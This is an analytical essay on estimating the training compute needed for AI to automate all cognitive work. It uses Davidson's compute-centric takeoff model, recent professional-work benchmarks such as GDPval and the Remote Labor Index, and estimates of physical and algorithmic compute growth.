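# What partial task automation by current language models implies about the compute needed for full automation

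## The compute requirement for full automation, and why partial automation is evidence about it

Language models already do part of the work of programmers, researchers and office workers. One common way to forecast when AI could do all of that work is to estimate how much training compute it would need. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, so a forecaster can ask how much would be enough for AI that does all cognitive work, and how soon developers will reach that amount.

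A total written as 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Forecasters measure the gap between two totals in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten, so going from 1e24 to 1e28 is an increase of 4 OOM, or a factor of 10,000.

If models built with a known amount of compute can do, say, a tenth of the work, some estimates of the compute needed to do all of it become hard to defend and others become more plausible. The strength of this evidence depends on how the share of work that AI can do rises with compute. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) explicitly models that relationship, and its default values are a convenient starting point.

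### The terms

Raw training compute is a poor basis for comparing models from different years, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year, here 2022. For example, a model trained with 1e26 FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2022 has 1e27 effective FLOP.

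This definition treats every new idea as something that reduces the compute required, so it assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough with methods already known. Davidson acknowledges that his framework covers the improvement and scaling of existing machine learning and leaves out the discovery of a new paradigm. Anyone who thinks current methods lack something essential will doubt that such an amount exists.

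Full automation is the point at which AI could readily do, to the standard of a human professional, every cognitive task that people did for pay in a base year. Davidson uses 2020 as the base year and calls such AI "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. A task does not count as one AI could readily do if it would first require a long or unprofitable reorganisation of the work. Manual jobs also include cognitive tasks. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a plumber looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second.

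The effective training compute at which full automation becomes possible is the full-automation requirement. Davidson's central value for it is 1e36 FLOP.

Below that level, AI can do some tasks and not others. The automated share is the fraction of tasks it could readily do, weighted by what people earn doing them. World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to labour, so an automated share of 1% would be worth roughly $500 billion a year and a share of 20% roughly $10 trillion. The automation curve gives the automated share at each level of effective compute, and the automation gap is the stretch of the curve between 20% and 100%. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOM. He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off wins such as automated driving could produce 5%, and by 50% the economy might already look transformed.

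The remaining distance is the gap between the training compute of the best existing models and the compute required for full automation. In July 2022, the largest training run had used about 3e24 FLOP, so if full automation requires 1e36 FLOP, the remaining distance was about 11.5 orders of magnitude.

### A curve inside a growth model

Davidson put the automation curve inside a simulation of economic growth. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and introduced a public version with adjustable settings in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

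The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the best model's effective compute by multiplying the quality of algorithms, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The curve converts effective compute into the share of tasks that are automated. AI then takes over that share of tasks in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms (research tasks are assumed to be automated slightly earlier), so output rises and research speeds up. The extra money and the better chips and algorithms raise effective compute in the next step.

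On the default curve, AI can readily do about 1% of tasks at 1e30 effective FLOP, 20% at 1e32 and all of them at 1e36. Only the 20% and 100% points are real estimates. The user enters the compute requirement for full automation and the gap between 20% and 100%, and the software sets the distance from 1% to 20% at half that gap, or 2 orders of magnitude by default. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson believes the distance from 1% to 20% is about as wide as the gap, or wider.

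He left the belief out because it would imply too much early automation when the requirement is low. If the requirement is 1e30 and the gap is 4 OOM, the 20% point is at 1e26, and an equally wide lower stretch puts the 1% point at 1e22. By 2022 developers had exceeded 1e22 by a factor of 300, yet AI was earning far less than the $500 billion a year that a 1% share would be worth. He therefore shaped the lower end of the curve for convenience, which is a problem because current models would be expected to fall there.

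The curve also reaches 100% at a finite amount of compute, but other modellers have chosen differently. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, assumes that the automated share rises with capability and approaches 100% without reaching it, which METR describes as a deliberately conservative assumption. On such a curve, full automation strictly requires infinite compute, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold such as 99% to get a numerical answer.

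### Where 1e36 came from

The requirement comes from analogies with biology. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", also for Open Philanthropy, combined estimates based on the brain and other biological systems with trends in machine learning. This produced a probability distribution over the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that raises the rate of economic growth about tenfold, with a median of 1e35 FLOP. Davidson added 1 OOM because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. Cotra used evidence about what AI could do at the time only to adjust the distribution for the fact that AI seemed nowhere near transformative.

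The distribution is very wide. Davidson knew that many people found its median high, and he repeated the whole analysis with a median of 1e31, which is 100,000 times lower.

Davidson states the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, but *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page of the online model, gives the same figure of 1e36 for 2022 algorithms. Two years of algorithmic progress come to about a quarter of an OOM at the slow pace the simulation assumes (a doubling every 2.5 years), or 0.8 OOM at the pace Davidson estimates for the preceding decade. Both differences are small compared with the spread in the requirement itself.

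Longer thinking time can substitute for training compute, which is a more serious complication. Davidson cites a result from OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He guesses that letting AI think for longer, which the 1e36 figure doesn't account for, could cut the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOM, possibly more.

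### The evidence for a gap of 4 OOM

Davidson estimated the gap from eight considerations and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Davidson's reading | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the requirement | A low requirement caps the gap | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | The 20% point lies above 1e27 FLOP, probably above 1e28 | 3 |
| Length of training horizon | More than 5 OOM | 2 |
| Differences between domains | About 5 OOM, with 8 plausible | 4 |
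| Improvement within one domain | About 5 OOM | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOM, with 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3 OOM, with 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

Evidence from AI itself mostly favours a wide gap. Davidson extrapolated the scores of GPT-style language models on a set of benchmarks and found that the last benchmark to pass 90% needed some 4 to 5 OOM more compute than the first. He cut that to 3 OOM to allow for more efficient training recipes, then added 2 because paid work is far more varied than language tests. He also compared OpenAI's GPT-2 with GPT-3, which took about 2.5 OOM more effective compute. He guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language-based tasks to performing all of them. Go suggests a much narrower gap, though it is a single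 game. Going from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world took only about 4 to 9 doublings of training compute, or 1 to 3 OOM.

The training horizon is how much data a model must process, on average, before a developer can tell whether a change to the model improved it. If the easy tasks need a horizon of only one second and the hardest need a year, the compute needed for training differs by a factor of 30 million, or about 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this little weight because the usefulness of the concept is debatable.

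Evidence from brains points the other way, toward a narrow gap. Among humans, a brain 10% larger seems to go with about 4.5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 such steps, or about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Training compute rises roughly with the square of a model's size, so a tenfold larger model needs about 100 times the training compute, a gap of 2 OOM. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic and raises the main objection himself, which is that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers but a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do so in their head. Brain comparisons put all minds on a single scale, but AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others, so it may do a fifth of the economy's work long before it can do the rest.

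The last row of the table concerns workplaces. Davidson imagines 100 elementary tasks, of which every job needs 90, and supposes that nobody can hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. AI could then improve for years while automating little work, after which partial and full automation would arrive almost together. Present experience bears most directly on this row. Programmers now hand pieces of their work to models without first reorganizing their jobs around them, which suggests that the barrier is lower than in the toy example, at least in software.

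Davidson's overall estimate is 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. It is a guess based on weak analogies, and its only input about the share of tasks already automated is the observation that this share was tiny in 2022.

### One number, two forecasts

The requirement matters because two separate forecasts hang on it. One is the date of full automation. The other is takeoff speed, here the number of years in which the automated share goes from 20% to 100%. To a first approximation both are a distance divided by a speed:

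- years until full automation = remaining distance ÷ growth of effective compute
- years of takeoff = automation gap ÷ growth of effective compute

In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson puts the past growth of effective compute in the largest training runs at about 1 OOM a year, with 0.5 from higher spending, 0.4 from better algorithms and 0.1 from cheaper computing. At this pace, the 11.5 OOM that remained in July 2022 would take until early 2034, with takeoff occupying the last four years. At half the pace, full automation would come in 2045, after an eight-year takeoff. Davidson also divides possible sizes of the gap alone by possible growth rates: 3.5 OOM at 1.3 OOM a year gives about three years, 1 OOM at 2 a year gives six months, and 8 OOM at 0.5 a year gives sixteen years.

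The full simulation gives different answers from simple division because the speed changes along the way. Crossing 4 OOM at an average of 0.5 OOM a year takes eight years, which is Davidson's simplest estimate of takeoff. A more careful treatment of human research and investment lengthens it to about twelve years, and adding AI's contribution shortens it to about five. If AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *f*). This minimum is 1.25 when AI does a fifth of the tasks, 2 when it does half and 4 when it does three quarters. Simple division is therefore more useful for seeing which way a forecast moves than for estimating the date.

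Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median year of full automation was 2043, and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the online version, gives 2045 and 3.6 years.) Lowering the median requirement from 1e36 to 1e31 brought full automation forward to 2033 and shortened takeoff to 1.7 years.

A lower compute requirement brings full automation sooner and also makes takeoff faster, because it limits the gap between a 20% share and full automation. If full automation is 6 OOM away and AI has not yet reached a 20% share, the gap must be smaller than 6 OOM. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 2 or 3 OOM with a requirement of 1e30, and 5 or 6 with 1e38 or more. A low requirement also speeds up takeoff through spending. The largest training run will still use a small fraction of the world's chips when takeoff begins,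 so a developer can increase training compute by an OOM or more by using a larger fraction. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of under a year at about 25% with a median requirement of 1e36, and about 40% with 1e31.

If the compute requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. The 20% point is then at a lower level of compute, so AI reaches it earlier and starts helping with research earlier.

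### The puzzle

Developers trained current language models with between 1e25 and 1e27 physical FLOP. The default curve has an automated share of 1% at 1e30 and 20% at 1e32. Better algorithms since 2022 raise the models' effective compute, but they would have to add 3 to 5 orders of magnitude for the models to reach even the 1% mark. Yet the models already do useful work in several professions.

Davidson's model used partial automation as evidence from the beginning, but there was so little of it when he wrote that the evidence pointed in the opposite direction. AI brought in less than $100 billion a year, so he concluded that it could not readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks. He built this conclusion into the simulations by redrawing the other inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on chips and algorithms.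 This cut the median gap from 4 OOM to 3.3.

Now that some tasks have been automated, Davidson's defaults need explaining or changing. Perhaps full automation requires less than 1e36, and the whole curve should shift toward less compute. Perhaps the requirement is about right but the curve is more stretched out, so that the first tasks need little compute and the last need as much as Davidson thought. Or perhaps people overstate current automation. A model that helps a programmer finish sooner may not have taken over any of the programmer's paid tasks, and the default curve would fit much better if the true share of tasks automated were well under 1%.

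The choice affects when full automation arrives and how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the automated share reaches 1% with models of 1e28 effective FLOP, 2 OOM earlier than the default. Sliding the whole curve down lowers the requirement to 1e34 and leaves the gap at 4 OOM. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, full automation comes two years sooner and takeoff lasts as long as before. Stretching the curve keeps the requirement at 1e36 and spreads the climb from 1% to 100% over 8 OOM instead of 6. If the proportions stay the same, the gap grows to 5.3 OOM and takeoff lasts over a year longer, while the simple division gives the same arrival date as before. A single observation of 1% at 1e28 fits both curves, and any mixture of them, equally well.

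The estimate takes several steps, most of which depend on the one before. A forecaster first has to define what counts as automated, then measure the automated share and place current models on the scale of effective compute. Measured speedups of workers give one estimate of the share, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete gives another. The forecaster can then use the share and the level of compute to extend the curve to 100%, but this extension would be too optimistic if the remaining tasks are harder in kind than those AI already does. After checking for this, the forecaster can revise the requirement and the gap together, because the same evidence bears on both, and put the new values back into the two divisions for arrival and takeoff.

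## Deciding what counts as automated

To measure the share of tasks that AI has automated, a forecaster first has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and how well AI must do a task for it to count. Researchers have made these choices very differently, which is why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test of professional work and 6% on another.

### Which tasks

Most measurements use one of four sets of tasks: coding, AI research, work that people can do remotely, or all cognitive work. Coding is comparatively easy to test and is one of the things AI does best, so the share of coding tasks that is automated is a poor guide to the share in the other sets.

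Even in AI research, coding is only part of the job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Writing code is mostly part of designing experiments. Existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and largely neglect the choice of what to try. The paper also reports that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Somebody still has to decide what that code should do and whether to accept it, so the figure doesn't show that AI does half of a Google engineer's job.

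Remote work is a much broader category, but it leaves out the thinking done in jobs that require someone on site, such as plumbing. Davidson counts that thinking as cognitive work.

The compute requirement for full automation covers all cognitive work, so the automated share should be measured across all cognitive work too. The share for AI research should be reported separately, because in Davidson's model automating that research speeds up everything else. He suggests that by the time AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it may have automated 40% of tasks in research on chips and algorithms. Mistaking the 40% for the economy's share would make full automation seem much closer than it is.

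### How much each task counts

The simplest method is to count every task equally, but tasks vary enormously in size. The 220 public tasks in OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) range in value from about $13 to more than $4,000, where a task's value is the hours an expert needs multiplied by the median wage in the occupation. The median value is $175 and the mean is $398, so a few large tasks account for much of the total. The benchmark's main score still counts every task equally. The models tested did best on tasks of under two hours and worse on longer ones, so weighting tasks by value would have lowered their scores.

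Weighting by hours would account for how long tasks take but count an hour of a lawyer's time the same as an hour of a clerk's. Davidson weights by economic value, which suits a model of economic growth because it links the automated share to output.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject weights based on the whole economy because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. They test AI on work such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Their choice of sectors makes sense for tracking where AI will earn money first, but full automation includes the omitted sectors.

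The weights also need a fixed base year, because automation changes what people pay for. Suppose AI takes over tasks that earned 20% of all wages in 2020, and their price then falls by 90%. If people buy the same amount as before, those tasks now make up 2/82 of spending, or about 2.4%. With current prices as weights, the automated share would appear to fall from 20% to 2.4%, even though AI still does the same tasks. A share based only on the work people still do for pay would be even more misleading, because it would leave out everything AI had already taken over. It could stay near zero all the way to full automation.

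Work is already changing in this way. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to spend more of their time verifying experiments as AI designs and runs more of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and clients were combining skills in new ways. Fixing the base year keeps the target from moving, but AI that can do every paid task of 2020 might fail at some tasks that people invent later.

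### The "readily automate" test

Under Davidson's test, AI could readily do a task if organisations would profit from the engineering work and workflow changes needed to use AI for it, and could complete both within a year if they made this a priority.

Under this test, a task can count as automated even if no organisation has handed it over to a model. If an insurer could have a model process its routine claims after six months of profitable work on its systems, that task counts today, even if the insurer never does the work. A hospital task that would first require three years of rebuilding records doesn't count, however well the model performs it in a demonstration.

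Davidson acknowledges that the one-year limit also narrows the automation gap, because AI that can do only parts of a workflow often requires more rearrangement than AI that can do all of it.

He distinguishes the ability to perform a task from the ability to automate it, which also requires enough computing capacity to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does the task. In his simulations, this capacity is rarely the constraint, and the training requirement depends mainly on whether AI can perform the work at all.

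The test measures capability, or what AI could do under reasonable conditions, while business statistics mostly measure adoption, or what organisations have done with it so far. The two can differ widely. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms use AI but executives report almost no net change in employment over three years. Neither figure measures the automated share. The 78% includes firms where staff just use a chatbot to polish emails, and the employment figure misses tasks that AI took over while staff moved to other work, as well as tasks that firms could hand over but haven't.

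Davidson himself inferred from AI's revenue that AI could do less than 1% of tasks in 2023, so his estimate depended on adoption. That was reasonable when AI earned so little. Revenue becomes a less reliable guide when models improve a great deal within the year that the test allows for adoption, because it then reflects the abilities of older models.

### What the main measures show

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval to measure capability directly. They chose the nine sectors that contribute most to US output and, within them, 44 well-paid occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, about 6% of the $50 trillion that Davidson assumes for world labour income. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and an example of the finished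 product. For the public tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's product with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 the figures were 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead uses a version of the test that rates models against one another, which doesn't yield a share of tasks. The company's later announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

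*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 whole freelance projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A typical one took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if the AI's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

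When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen sixteenfold in about a year.

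Part of the earlier rise came from a better setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until the first had fixed it. Davidson's test allows a year of engineering, so these gains should count. But they mean that the automated share depends on more than effective training compute, and a forecaster who credits the whole increase to training will overestimate how steeply the share rises with that compute.

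The quality score alone doesn't show whether adopting AI would save money, so cost matters under the test as well. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At its 15.8% success rate, each acceptable project would cost about $950 if every attempt used the full amount, compared with an average of $633 for a professional. A firm could lower that cost considerably by giving the AI only the kinds of project it usually completes.

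The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Anthropic's model Claude for, based on observed use. It is good evidence of where people find AI worth trying, but weak evidence of the automated share, because a conversation about a task may end with a finished product, a useful hint or a failure that the user has to repair. It also leaves out tasks that nobody has brought to Claude, even if Claude could do them. Patwardhan and colleagues treat such usage data as a lagging indicator, since new technologies can take years or decades to spread through an economy.

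### Why one model gets 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case because it has a score on both benchmarks. Longer projects look like an obvious explanation, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the human completion time rises. (Forecasts based on the length of tasks assume that it does.)

The kind of work seems to matter more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Projects in the Remote Labor Index often require operating design or video software and noticing what looks wrong, which current agents do badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

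Other results support this explanation. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, OpenAI reports 46.9% for GPT-5.5 and 40.5% for Claude Fable 5. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5 completes two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. If the benchmarks differed only in how strictly they were marked, the same model would score higher on both.

The bar for counting a task as automated can still change a score enormously. In the original GDPval study, GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in roughly 39% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues then had other experts review its losses. These experts rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, disagreed with the original verdict in 23%, and rated the rest, nearly half, as acceptable but weaker than the human version. If the bar were "good enough to use" instead of "as good as the expert", GPT-5 would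 have passed on roughly 80% of the tasks.

Whether a task counts as automated also depends on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it so that its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score human evaluators gave. It still ranked the models correctly, so automated judging may be adequate for comparing models. But estimating the compute needed for full automation depends on the scores themselves, not just the ranking, so it still requires human judges.

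### One job, three bars

How much of a research analyst's week counts as automated can depend heavily on the bar we choose. The hours in this example are invented, but the tasks are ordinary. "AI can help" means the analyst works faster or better with it. "AI does it under review" means AI produces the work and the analyst checks and corrects it. "AI takes it over" means the work needs no more checking than a competent colleague's would.

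| Part of the week | Hours | AI can help | AI does it under review | AI takes it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and cleaning data | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Writing code and making charts | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Drafting reports | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Talking to colleagues and sources | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing what to study | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 36 | 20 | 6 |

The automated share of the same job, with the same model, is 90%, 50% or 15%.

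Review takes up more time than the middle figure suggests. In GDPval, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time when an expert tries the model once and does the task alone if the result falls short:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without it. If success rose to GPT-5.5's 84.9% and nothing else changed, the expert would work 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would give a factor of only 3.6, because reviewing its work would still take over a quarter of the original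 time. The formula is a little hard on AI, since professionals often review one another's work too and the calculation ignores that. (Converting measured speedups of real workers into an automated share raises further problems.)

Epoch AI has applied several standards for success when testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average. That may be very helpful to an employee, but a model that does two thirds of every task has automated none of them if a person must finish each one. The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

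### The bar that the requirement needs

Full automation requires AI to match a human professional, so a task counts as automated when AI can take it over completely. If AI can do all of the analyst's data cleaning, those hours count, even though the analyst keeps the job and spends the time on something else.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this standard, because it tests whether a client would accept the finished project. But its range of tasks is much too narrow. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with other people, work whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which was hard to evaluate on their platform. GDPval covers more of the economy's well-paid office work, but Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. They also told the models exactly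 what to do. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that GPT-5 had to work out more of the context, it performed worse.

Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that progress on either benchmark should go along with real usefulness, but that high scores would not show that AI can automate a digital profession from end to end. The omissions suggest that GDPval's 85% is far above the true automated share. The Remote Labor Index could be wrong in either direction. Its projects come with clear briefs, which helps AI, but they lean towards visual and audio work, which is harder for AI than the writing and administration that fill many office jobs. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of all cognitive work.

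### How the wrong bar biases the requirement

If the bar for counting a task as automated is too low, the estimated share of automated tasks will be too high. Current models will then seem closer to full automation than they are, and the estimate of the compute needed to reach it will be too low.

Davidson's default curve shows how large the error can be. On that curve, going from 1% to 20% automation takes 2 OOM of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 4. If the whole economy resembled the analyst's week, and we interpolate linearly between those points, an automated share of 90% would leave 0.5 OOM to go, 50% would leave 2.5, and 15% would leave about 4.5. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, the choice of bar alone moves the projected date of full automation by about four years.

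GPT-5.5's actual scores give an even wider range. Full automation is 0.8 OOM of compute away if the automated share is 84.9%, and 5.4 OOM away if it is 6.3%. The two compute requirements differ by a factor of about 50,000.

The bar for counting work as automated can also be too high. Counting only whole jobs would put the automated share of the analyst's work at zero until AI could do all 40 hours of it. Waiting for employment to fall would measure adoption rather than capability. Either method makes the share too low and the inferred compute requirement too high, so a forecaster using it would expect full automation later than the evidence warrants and would have little warning as it approached.

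A forecaster can count a task as automated when AI only helps with it, as long as the whole forecast uses that definition. The forecast then estimates the compute AI needs to help with every task, which is less than full automation requires. It is a mistake to measure today's share of automated tasks by whether AI can help, and then extrapolate from it to the compute AI needs to replace people.

A low bar for what counts as automated can bias the estimated automation gap instead of the compute requirement for full automation. A forecaster who is confident that full automation needs 1e36 FLOP may respond to an inflated share by stretching the curve rather than sliding it. This puts the 20% point at too little compute, so the automation gap looks too wide and takeoff too slow. Another forecaster might respond to the same error by sliding the curve, and so expect full automation too soon.

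## Placing current models on the compute scale

To estimate the compute needed for full automation from the share of tasks already automated, a forecaster has to know how much effective compute went into the models that automated them. This requires estimating both the physical FLOP of the training run and the gain from better algorithms since 2022. The FLOP estimate is usually accurate to within a factor of ten, but the estimate of algorithmic gain is far less certain and accounts for most of the error in the result.

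### Counting the operations

For a language model, a simple rule gives the physical total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it trains on. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that working out how to adjust the parameters then takes twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

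Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published its parameter count and its number of training tokens. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or about 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives the same figure.

Most leading developers now keep these numbers secret, so outsiders estimate training compute from hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach, typically 30% to 50%. In Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), the largest models of 2026 train for three months on 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 2e15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed. This comes to about 1.3e27 FLOP.

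Nesov then infers what kind of model would suit such a run. It would have 10 trillion parameters, with 1.3 trillion active on any one token, and would train on 160 trillion tokens. In a sparse model like this, the rule of 6 applies to the active parameters. Using all 10 trillion would give nearly 1e28 FLOP, which is 0.9 OOM too high.

A third method infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is quite accurate, but using these estimates to forecast how capability depends on compute is circular, because they are themselves inferred from capability. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from this method, so Llama is a better starting point, even though its total is almost the same as theirs.

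### The anchor for late 2024

In early 2025, a common estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 each year. It came from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who looked at pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two and a half years after the start of 2022. The algorithmic gain over that time is 3^2.5, or about 16, so the model's effective compute is about 6e26 FLOP. OpenAI's o1, released later that year, probably had more. OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, but using its price as a rough guide to size gives about 1e27 FLOP.

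Price is a weak guide, but the same figure comes out without it. A developer who repeated Llama's 3.8e25 FLOP at the end of 2024 would have had three years of algorithmic progress, a factor of 27, and 27 × 3.8e25 is 1.0e27. About 1e27 effective FLOP is therefore a fair anchor for the best models of late 2024. (Combined with the share of work those models could automate, it gives an estimate of the full-automation requirement.)

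### Carrying the anchor forward to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put the growth of physical compute at 4 to 5 times a year. Multiplying the lower figure by 3 for algorithms gives 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, or 1.08 OOM a year. Two years at this rate would multiply the anchor by 144, so the best models of late 2026 would have about 1.4e29 effective FLOP. They would be 0.8 OOM short of the 1% mark on Davidson's default curve and 6.8 OOM short of 1e36, compared with 11.5 OOM in July 2022.

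The physical half of this projection has held up well. Fourfold annual growth from 3.8e25 implies a run of about 6e26 by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts growth since 2020 at 5 times a year, which would imply a run of 9.5e26. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26. Nesov's figure of 1.3e27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a guess. All three figures are within 0.4 OOM of the projection.

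The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold every year. A forecaster who assumes that the best model is also the largest may place it too high on the compute scale.

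The algorithmic half is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's new best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. This rate includes gains from better data and post-training (the work developers do on a model after pre-training), as well as from better algorithms in the narrow sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 5× a year based on Meta's first LLaMA models and 4× based on LLaMA 2, with intervals from 1× or 2× up to 10×.

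The estimates vary so much because few models have both known training compute and scores that can be compared across several years. Researchers also have to assume how much extra compute improves scores, and if they assume it helps only a little, they must attribute more of the observed improvement to algorithms. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Ho now accepts that correcting this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of 9.

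Small differences in the annual rate become enormous over the five years from the start of 2022 to the end of 2026:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Total gain | Effective FLOP of a 5e26 run | Effective FLOP of a 1.3e27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32 | 1.6e28 | 4.2e28 |
| 3× | 243 | 1.2e29 | 3.2e29 |
| 3× until the end of 2024, then 10× | 2,700 | 1.4e30 | 3.5e30 |
| 10× | 100,000 | 5e31 | 1.3e32 |

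The two physical compute totals differ by a factor of 2.6, while the highest and lowest algorithmic gains differ by a factor of 3,000. If the algorithmic gain is 3x a year, both runs are close to the projected 1.4e29. If it is 10x a year throughout, current models would already be at around 20% on the default curve.

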